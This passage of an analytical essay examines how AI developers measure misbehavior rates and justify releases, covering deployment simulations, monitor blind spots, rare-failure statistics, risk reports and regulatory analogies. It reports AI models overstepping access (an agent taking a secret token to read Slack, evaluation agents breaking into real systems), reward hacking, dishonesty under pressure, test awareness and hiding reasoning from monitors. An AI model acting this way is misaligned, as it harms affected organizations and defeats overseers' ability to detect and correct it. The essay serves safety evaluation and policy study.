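| 4 | 0 tasks | 0 tasks | |

The 95% confidence interval for the 53% reduction is 30% to 69%, using the earlier method for the ratio of two rates. Some improvement is therefore likely, but doubling the number of tasks would be enough to cancel it. One kind of misbehavior, searching for credentials, became more common. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

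These results compare two simulations with each other; they don't compare a forecast with what Astra later did. To check realism, OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In an earlier and more direct check, GPT-5.4 redid its own past work in simulation, and its misbehavior rates roughly matched the real ones. The same method predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories, so it doesn't always favor the newer model.

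Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Stated awareness could produce a false reduction in misbehavior of at most about 7%. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%. Awareness that the models didn't state could still affect the result.

A more serious concern is that the monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's, because it relies on the model's written reasoning and Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. For this to explain the whole 53% reduction, the share of severe misbehavior that the monitor catches would have to be less than half as high for Astra as for Sol. That is a big difference, but the simulation can't rule it out.

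The same weakness affects the safeguards in use. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to all of Astra's external work with tools, which should increase the share of failures caught. But if the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) reveals less, each monitor will catch fewer failures. OpenAI's tests suggest that monitors can catch many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, but that subtle sabotage is much harder to distinguish from an honest mistake. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher who worked on the deployment simulation study, as being "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing CoT monitorability".

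### Failures too rare to count

Neither model produced a severity-4 case in 54,218 tasks, but the true rate could still be above zero. When a test of *n* independent runs finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is about 1 in 18,000, or 55 cases per million similar tasks. The test also can't show which model is safer in this respect, since both scored zero.

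Sampling more conversations helps only up to a point. OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a smaller test. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer on the first try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The researchers measure each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when that probability is tiny. They then track how the highest probabilities grow as they test more prompts, and extend that trend to larger numbers of prompts.

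For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻³ probability. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 cuts the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase cuts it by another quarter, to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful answer about 2% of the time, even if no prompt in the original test of 1,000 did so more than about 0.1% of the time.

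More formally, the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). If *Q*(*n*) is the score that only 1 in *n* prompts exceeds, they assume that for large *n*:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*

They estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test and use the line to predict the scores for larger *n*. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

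Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is imprecise for a system card, but much more informative than a test rate of zero. Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

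When the method uses only ten prompts, its forecast depends heavily on which ones are in the test. The researchers also assumed that prompts in use would resemble those in the test, but real attackers adapt. They checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of conversations assumes that the trend continues well beyond the range they checked.

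Estimating tiny probabilities can also take a huge number of runs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce that number by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer to correct for the change. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, for example, counts as one-thousandth of an answer. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models without the developer's help.

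The same researchers also showed that a standard comparison can miss a difference in rare behavior. They gave several small, openly available models 313 harmful requests and sampled one answer to each, then 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on the first try. After 10,000 tries, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Someone who repeated one of these requests that many times would therefore be more likely to get a harmful answer from Llama.

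Grader errors may inflate these figures. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% with the same grader, so errors can't fully explain the figures, but they could affect some models more than others.

### Fewer failures, more damage

Failures can also become more severe as they become less frequent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports less reward hacking than with Opus 4.6, but also new kinds of hack. A new kind can matter more than you would expect from its share of runs, because users don't know to look for it and graders built to catch older hacks may miss it.

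Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on harder and more remote climbs. A more capable model similarly gets harder tasks, broader access and less supervision. When it misbehaves, it can do more damage and may be harder to stop.

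The two statements are compatible because the first is about the misbehavior rate and the second is about expected harm. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often but each failure does twenty times as much damage, the expected harm doubles. The argument doesn't establish that this happened with Mythos Preview, since nobody has measured the harm per failure well enough to do the calculation. Anthropic also gave the model only to selected partners, which reduced the opportunities for misbehavior.

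Failures can be severe even during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

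## Whether being no worse than the last model justifies release

Every model described so far misbehaves sometimes, so a developer that releases one has to decide how much misbehavior to accept. One way to decide is to compare the model with one that people already use. This is the comparative safety argument:

1. The predecessor was acceptable.
2. The new model misbehaves no more than the predecessor.
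3. People will use the new model in similar ways and it has similar powers, so it will do no more harm.
4. The new model is therefore acceptable.

Developers seldom state the whole argument, but a phrase such as "comparably low" invites readers to supply the rest.

### Testing the premises

The developer's decision to release the previous model doesn't make that model acceptable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked about 80% of impossible tasks, and a successor that did the same would pass a test that only required it to be no worse. If the developer accepted the predecessor only because it was no worse than the model before it, then that earlier model's release needs justifying too, and at some point somebody must have judged a model on other grounds.

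A defender can fairly reply that after months of use, the developer knows what users complained about in the previous model and what its monitors caught, which no test before release can provide. But this record contains only the failures that someone noticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. Anthropic found it in August, after it had released Opus 4.6 and used it as the baseline for Claude Mythos Preview.

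The incident reveals little about ordinary use, because it happened in a cybersecurity evaluation that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. But it was a serious failure, and the evidence went unnoticed in the company's files for seven months. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, didn't include it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal sources, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This turned up the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. Searching records this widely provides much better evidence than an absence of complaints.

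The claim that a new model misbehaves no more than the last one rests on test results. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as saying that "safer than its predecessor" means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anthropic gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a test that counts refusals but fail people who need help.

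Failing to find a difference between two models is much easier than showing that there isn't one. If each model ran once per scenario, the sandbox results are consistent with a misbehavior rate for Claude Mythos 5.2 anywhere from 34% lower to 35% higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5. That would support saying that the test found no clear difference, but not that it showed Mythos 5.2 to be no worse.

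Drug researchers handle this problem with non-inferiority trials. They decide in advance how much worse a new drug may be, and the drug passes only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. If the margin were a 20% relative increase, the sandbox comparison would fail, and two models that both misbehave about 3.2% of the time would need roughly 7,000 independent runs each to have an even chance of passing. An advantage of this approach is that a small test counts against the developer, whereas a small test makes it easier to call two models comparable when the developer only looks for a significant difference.

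"No more" also needs a definition when a model gets better in some ways and worse in others. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but left out known obstacles more often. A developer can't use the argument to decide whether that is acceptable without some way to weigh one misbehavior against another.

The premise that the new model will have similar use and capabilities to the last one is the hardest to defend for a flagship model, since developers usually release one because it can do more. The same misbehavior rate can then mean more harm, because people may use the model more and its failures may be more severe.

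Developers can sometimes make the premise true. OpenAI's October 2025 update changed how ChatGPT's default model responded to people in distress, while the product and its users stayed the same. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, which limited its use even though its capabilities had grown. The premise is therefore most plausible for small updates and restricted releases.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument works only if "acceptable" means the same thing at both releases. A new car no more dangerous than one from 1970 would not be acceptable today, because manufacturers now know how to build safer ones. Similarly, if a developer learns how to prevent a misbehavior easily, matching the old rate may no longer be good enough.

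### When comparison is a good guide

The predecessor's record is most useful when the developer trained the new model in a similar way and people will use it for similar purposes. OpenAI's study of deployment simulation supports this, since GPT-5.2's misbehavior rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well overall as the simulation did. But safety reviewers can't predict a sudden change from the predecessor's record, and sudden changes are what they most need to catch.

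Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids some errors that would distort an absolute rate. If a grader misses a third of all misbehavior, a reported rate of 0.8% means a true rate of 1.2%, so a developer that promised to stay below 1% has broken its promise. The ratio between the two models' rates is still correct, as long as the grader misses the same share for both.

A more practical reason is that withholding an improved model leaves people using a worse one. Suppose people give the old model 10 million tasks over three months and it misbehaves in 4% of them. The new model misbehaves in 3%, and the developer thinks three more months of work would reduce that to 1%. If the developer releases the model now, there will be 300,000 cases of misbehavior over those months, compared with 400,000 if a strict limit of 1% forces it to wait.

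The argument for release is strong when the new model replaces the old one and everything else stays the same. A one-third increase in use would cancel the benefit, as would failures that were one-third more harmful. The developer also has to finish the extra work after release, when there is less pressure to do it. The argument also assumes that the old model has to stay available. If that model's 4% misbehavior rate is unacceptable, the developer could withdraw or restrict it.

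Developers can similarly argue that a model adds little risk if competitors already sell something equally dangerous. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is supposed to be candid in its periodic Risk Reports about the overall risk, even when a model adds little to it. This is sensible because if every developer counted only the risk it added to what others had already released, the total could keep rising without any of them having a reason to stop.

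### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how comparison can enter a safety argument that is meant to hold without it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report was published on August 14 and covers the period to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. The most capable models covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2.

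The misalignment part of the report concerns catastrophic harm, so a model could hack many coding tests without affecting the rating much. The company considers eight ways a model might cause such harm, including undermining safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models, and copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work.

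Anthropic divides the risk according to whether it already has reason to think the misalignment exists (known or unknown) and how widely it appears. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of situations, so it should show up in training or tests. Context-dependent misalignment appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is:

Risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nothing prevents

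Eight claims then argue that these factors are small or deal with risks outside the formula. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it didn't write out the whole argument again. Its system card gives the changes to each claim, which thezvi summarizes:

| Claim in August 2026 | Change for Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Weaker, because the model's covert capabilities are stronger |
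| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | None |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Weaker, through Claim 3.4 |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker, through Claim 4.4 |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | None |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | None |
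| 7. The threat modeling is sufficient | None |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | None |

Covert capabilities are the abilities a model would need to act against its developer without getting caught. Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing when to misbehave. In his *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but he worries that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize.

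For Claim 2, Anthropic has to argue that the misbehavior it has already seen wouldn't lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz accepts this for catastrophic harm but thinks Anthropic may be too confident that the misbehavior isn't systematic.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. The first is that experience with earlier models makes unknown severe pervasive misalignment unlikely in the new ones, which is a comparative safety argument within the larger one. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also had a section on experience with prior models. The other three arguments rest on experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the models, and its alignment assessment (Claim 3.4), the tests and reviews that produce many of the rates in its system cards. Anthropic lists as one limitation of Claim 3.4 that capabilities and behavior might change suddenly with scale, which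 would make experience with smaller models a poor guide.

Anthropic is less confident about Claim 4, and Mowshowitz thinks the support for it is weak and based mostly on past experience. He also doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. The misalignment could appear only when the model is confident nobody is testing it.

Much of the case for Claim 5 is that a model would have to think about causing serious harm or attempt it many times, and that Anthropic would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic ran about 141,000 evaluations with unintended internet access, that its models broke into real systems three times during them, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. The objection is strong, though for the claim to hold, Anthropic has to detect only one attempt in a long series, which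 is easier than detecting every incident promptly.

He rejects Claim 6, because pervasive misalignment that went undetected probably wasn't contained either. If Anthropic were so wrong about its own model, it is hard to see what would support even the modest claim of "somewhat likely". He also rejects Claim 7, because ruling out eight pathways is reassuring about other dangers only if the eight are representative, and Anthropic designed its defenses with those eight in mind. He points to the break-in at Hugging Face, where much of the damage seemed incidental to what OpenAI's agents were trying to do.

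Claim 8 covers misalignment that someone creates on purpose, for example by planting harmful training data. Because Anthropic rates this risk "low" and not "very low", the overall rating can't be lower than "low", regardless of the other claims. Anthropic says the first seven claims would support "very low" for the risks they cover, and that it chose "low" because of its uncertainty.

### What the Mythos 5.2 update leaves out

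Anthropic says its conclusions were overdetermined, meaning it had more evidence than it needed, so they still hold despite the weaker claims. Whether they do depends on how independent the evidence is. Suppose three arguments support a conclusion, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is false only if all three are wrong. If the arguments are independent, the chance of that is 0.1%. If a new model raises each argument's chance of being wrong to 15%, the chance that the conclusion is false rises to about 0.34%, which is still low but more than three times as high.

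Extra arguments provide much less support if they share an assumption. Suppose all three arguments fail whenever models have strong covert capabilities, and there is a 5% chance that models have them. The conclusion then has at least a 5% chance of failing, however many such arguments Anthropic adds.

This matters because, as Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic acknowledged in August that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claims 5 and 6 rely on Anthropic detecting harmful behavior before it becomes catastrophic, which is harder when a model is better at hiding it. So it is surprising that the update lists Claim 1 as weaker but Claims 5 and 6 as unchanged. Anthropic may have judged the effect too small to mention, or better monitoring may have offset it. A list of changes is most useful if it shows how each change affects the claims that depend on it.

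Mowshowitz likes the format and says such frequent releases probably make something like it unavoidable. He also agrees, for now, that Mythos 5.2's worrying behavior isn't bad enough to invalidate the argument. But he fears the format encourages Anthropic to repeat its earlier case and dismiss each new change as marginal, "sustaining arguments past their point of credulity".

He seems right about both. An update directs attention to what is new, which is hard to find in a 186-page report. But its writer starts from a conclusion the company has already published and asks whether a change is big enough to overturn it, and a small change almost never is. A full report every few months, like the ones Anthropic has committed to, limits the problem if the company reconsiders each claim instead of copying it forward.

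According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. Specifying the scope is a good safeguard because the developer has to say in advance when the old argument stops applying.

### METR's review

METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence in it supported the claims, but not whether Anthropic had left out anything important.

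Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced that it would give independent evaluators more access, and METR expects different terms next time.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's verdict as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. For the models of July 2026, the second part is what matters most. It is some independent support for the premise that the predecessor was acceptable. For later models, the doubts about methodology matter more. When Anthropic updates the claims for a new model, it reuses the method as well as the conclusion, so a flaw that did no harm in July could matter once a model is more capable.

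In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was over how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem, given that the model was aware of being tested. In August, Anthropic argued that such awareness only partly undermines the assessment. In November, it recorded the argument based on the assessment as weaker for Mythos 5.2 because of the model's greater capabilities.

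METR had much better access for its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A model can therefore be acceptable to release and still be a poor baseline for the next one, if it leaves little margin for safety.

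### How small increases accumulate

Suppose that ten successive models each misbehave 10% more often than the one before, and that the developer calls each of them comparable to its predecessor. The increases multiply:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A misbehavior rate could rise from 5% to 13% over ten releases without any single release raising it by much more than a percentage point. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its third successor, Mythos 5.2, in November. At that pace, ten releases would take about two years.

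If each new model misbehaved 10% more often than the last, the developer might never notice. With 1,000 runs of each model, a rise from 5% to 5.5% has a 95% confidence interval from a 24% reduction to a 60% increase, so the developer could honestly call the two rates "comparable". Distinguishing the rise from chance would take about 15,000 runs of each model, but comparing the tenth successor with the original would take only about 110. A developer can therefore detect this drift with few runs if it keeps an old model as a second baseline.

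Statisticians call the same problem in drug trials biocreep. If each new drug can be slightly worse than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug that barely works.

The example shows what comparison permits, not necessarily what developers do. Improvements compound too, and ten successive 10% reductions would leave about 35% of the original rate. On Anthropic's sandbox test, two releases after Mythos 5 cut the rate by 92%. Small random changes in both directions would also largely cancel. Accumulating increases are mainly a danger when something pushes the rate steadily upward, such as training that rewards finished tasks more than honest reports, and when nobody compares models more than one release apart.

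Anthropic's risk ratings have risen over time. In 2025, it rated the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible. In April 2026, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would need to make faster progress on mitigations to keep risks low. The rating rose to "low" in August and stayed there for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic changed its definition of this risk over that period, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. But they show how small increases in risk accumulate and how a developer can make this visible. Readers could see from the change from "very low" to "low" that the overall level of risk had risen, which another "slightly higher" would not have shown.

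Smaller declines are easier to excuse. Mowshowitz noticed that Mythos 5.2 scored lower than the previous model on some tests of how it handles harmful and harmless requests. He found it odd that Anthropic had allowed this, but he wasn't worried, because most of the scores were still very high and he suspected the grading was often wrong. That is reasonable for one release, but if every reviewer reasons this way about every release, nobody will object until the scores are no longer high.

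### Railways, medical devices and the EU Code

Regulators in other fields have relied on comparison for decades. French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The European railway standard EN 50126 lists it among several ways to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Under GAMAB, a new guided transport system, such as a metro line, must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing system. A French decree of May 2003 wrote a similar rule into law, with "equivalent" in place of "as good".

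The rationale is that existing railways have long records and the public accepts their level of safety, so engineers can use that level as a target without deciding how many deaths are tolerable. The words "at least" encourage progress, and "globally" lets designers accept more of one risk in return for less of another.

A weakness of GAMAB is that it compares total risk, so a new system can pass even if it is more dangerous for some people. If it cuts expected passenger deaths from 10 to 5 but raises deaths among track workers from 2 to 6, the total falls from 12 to 11 and the system passes. An average misbehavior rate can hide a regression in the same way. GAMAB also works poorly for a new kind of system, because there is nothing equivalent to compare it with.

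A later EU regulation on railway risk assessment, No 402/2013, sets stricter conditions for using an existing system as a reference. The reference must have proved acceptably safe in use, and its functions, interfaces, operating conditions and environment must be similar to those of the system being assessed. It must also still qualify for approval. This last condition protects against accumulation, because engineers can't rely on an old approval that the authorities would no longer grant. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to ask whether the developer would release the predecessor now, given what it has since learned.

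American medical device law shows what can happen without such a condition. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can sell many kinds of devices after showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the company must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

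Congress created this system in 1976, when it first required approval for high-risk devices but left existing ones on the market. Without a route based on equivalence, established companies would have had a large advantage over new competitors, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have had to review every small improvement from the beginning. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval, and that the process focuses on equivalence, not safety.

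A new device can become the predicate for the next one, creating a chain of predicates. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through 95 devices and more than five decades. These predicates included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had abandoned because they failed too often. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed further surgery.

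The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it to be misbranded or adulterated, but a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as one. In *JAMA* in 2023, Kadakia and colleagues reported that devices whose predicates had been subject to the FDA's most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. This suggests that a predicate's record deserves more attention than the law gives it, though it doesn't prove that the later devices inherited the fault.

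In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that 510(k) clearance doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the system. It added that it wasn't calling devices already on sale unsafe. Most chains don't end in a disaster like the ASR XL, and patients have benefited from faster access to improved devices. The FDA kept the system, and in 2023 it proposed guidance that encourages companies to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

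The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies a similar idea to AI models. Its safety and security chapter lets developers that have signed it treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model for a particular systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk such as loss of control. The main benefit is that they don't need independent outside evaluations of the new model for that risk. This spares scarce evaluators from repeating work on a model that adds no new danger.

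A reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. It must also have no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

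These conditions address the premise about similar powers much more directly than a system card's comparison of misbehavior rates does. They also offer some protection against chains of comparisons, because on a strict reading, a model that skipped outside evaluation hasn't completed the full assessment and can't be a reference for the next model. But the provision accepts older models without the full assessment, an exception that resembles the one Congress made for medical devices in 1976. The provision is too new to have a record of failures like that of the 510(k) system.

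The Code's provision would probably not help with a release like Mythos 5.2. Anthropic recorded that the model's covert capabilities were stronger than those of the models in the August report, and the Code tells developers to look for known differences of that kind. The provision is better suited to a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has already passed a full assessment, including the Code's criteria for acceptable risk.

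## What an absolute threshold would require

An absolute threshold is a limit on a misbehavior rate or a risk, set in advance and independent of any earlier model. A developer could call each of ten successive models comparable to the last even if the rate more than doubled over the series, but a rate that kept rising would eventually cross an absolute threshold.

### The parts of a threshold

A promise to keep a misbehavior rate below 1% is not yet a usable threshold, because the developer could meet it by choosing easier tasks or a narrower definition of misbehavior. A usable threshold names the behavior, the population of tasks, the unit, the level, the confidence required and what happens if the model crosses it. Here are two imaginary examples, one for a serious behavior and one for a minor one:

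| Part | Serious behavior | Minor behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Deleting data or disabling a security control without permission | Praising a user's work more than its quality justifies |
| Population | Simulated agent work based on customers' recent tasks | Recent conversations in which users ask for feedback |
| Unit | Hour of agent work | Conversation |
| Level | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
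| Confidence | 95% that the true rate is below the level | 95% that the true rate is below the level |
| If crossed | No release with permission to change files until the developer fixes the model and it passes a new test | Release can go ahead, but the developer publishes the result and has three months to fix the problem |

The limit for the serious behavior is per hour because a developer could pass a per-task limit more easily by testing short tasks.

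The thresholds come from estimates of harm. Suppose customers will use the agent for 10 million hours a year, safeguards will stop 90% of failures, and the developer will accept at most 100 unstopped failures a year. The limit is then 100 / (10 million × 0.1), or 1 failure in 10,000 hours. If each unstopped failure costs $10,000 to repair, the expected cost is 10 cents per hour of work. Excessive praise might waste $5 of a user's time, and no safeguard catches it, so a rate of 1 in 50 conversations gives the same expected cost of 10 cents per conversation.

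The limit on the serious behavior can therefore be 200 times as strict even if we care only about average harm. It could be made stricter still because some deleted data can't be recovered and the damage may fall on people who never chose to use the agent, whereas a user who gets too much praise can usually ignore it.

A model can improve on its predecessor and still fail an absolute threshold. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra committed severe misbehavior 53% less often than its predecessor, but still did so in about 1 in 1,600 tasks. If the limit had been 1 in 10,000 tasks, Astra would have failed with a rate about six times too high.

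### How many clean runs it takes

To check a strict limit, a developer needs a lot of runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* for a test with no failures comes from finding the *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so *np* ≈ −log(0.05) ≈ 3, and

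*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a single failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 runs in total, and if two occur, about 63,000. The developer has to fix the number of runs in advance, because otherwise it could keep testing until the result looked good.

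A model that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A developer can fail fewer good models by doing more runs and allowing a few failures, but that costs more.

Grader errors add to the work. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the developer needs 37,500 clean runs instead of 30,000. A grader that wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000 would produce about 30 flags for people to check in 30,000 runs, even if the model never failed.

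The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, and they seldom are. A developer might get its 30,000 runs by running 300 scenarios 100 times each. A standard correction estimates how many independent runs the test is worth:

Effective runs = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *m* is the number of runs per scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0, all 30,000 runs count as independent and the upper limit is 1 in 10,000. If *ρ* is 0.1, the test is equivalent to about 2,750 independent runs and the limit is about 1 in 900. If *ρ* is 1, it is equivalent to only 300, one per scenario, and the limit is 1 in 100.

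A developer can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, because *ρ* depends on whether failures cluster. The developer can estimate it from a more common misbehavior, or take the cautious approach and count each scenario once. With a narrow test, the cautious approach rules out only very high failure rates. Anthropic's blackmail and murder tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 used variants of three basic scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, a test with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

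This is why it helps to sample tasks from real use, as in deployment simulation. Drawing 30,000 different tasks from past conversations takes less work than writing 30,000 different scenarios. The limit for minor behavior is much easier to check. If the grader finds excessive praise in no more than about 83 of 5,000 separate conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

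### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI has published a numerical limit on a misbehavior rate. xAI (2025), in the December version of its safety framework, makes it a condition of deployment that a model's dishonesty rate stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test. MASK first asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. The model is dishonest if it contradicts its own belief.

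The framework names a behavior, a population and a level, and it makes deployment depend on the result. It doesn't require any level of confidence, so a model with a measured rate of 49% passes even if the interval around that figure includes 51%. Grok 4, xAI's flagship when it adopted the limit in August 2025, had scored 43%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that its successor scored 49% with reasoning, very close to the limit, and 46% without. The newer model was therefore less honest than the old one on this test but still acceptable under the framework. An absolute threshold can miss a regression like this, although it can also catch a high rate that a comparison would miss.

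The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes xAI's choice of test more than the number. xAI used MASK as its criterion for loss of control, but according to the post, MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The objection seems right, since a chatbot that lies about a fact under pressure is very different from one that evades its developer. xAI explains that loss-of-control scenarios are hard to specify, so it measures tendencies, such as deception, that might make them worse. That justifies tracking the rate, but it doesn't explain why 49% would be acceptable and 51% would not.

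The post also reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, with a rate of 71.9%. The framework made no exception for coding tools, though xAI gave reasons for releasing the model anyway. There may be good reasons to treat a coding tool differently from a general chatbot, but a limit provides little assurance if the developer can decide on exceptions after seeing the score.

xAI set a stricter limit for misuse. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test of biology and chemistry. Here again the population matters. On a broader set of requests that violate xAI's policies, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. Those rates would miss a limit of 1 in 20, but the limit doesn't apply to them.

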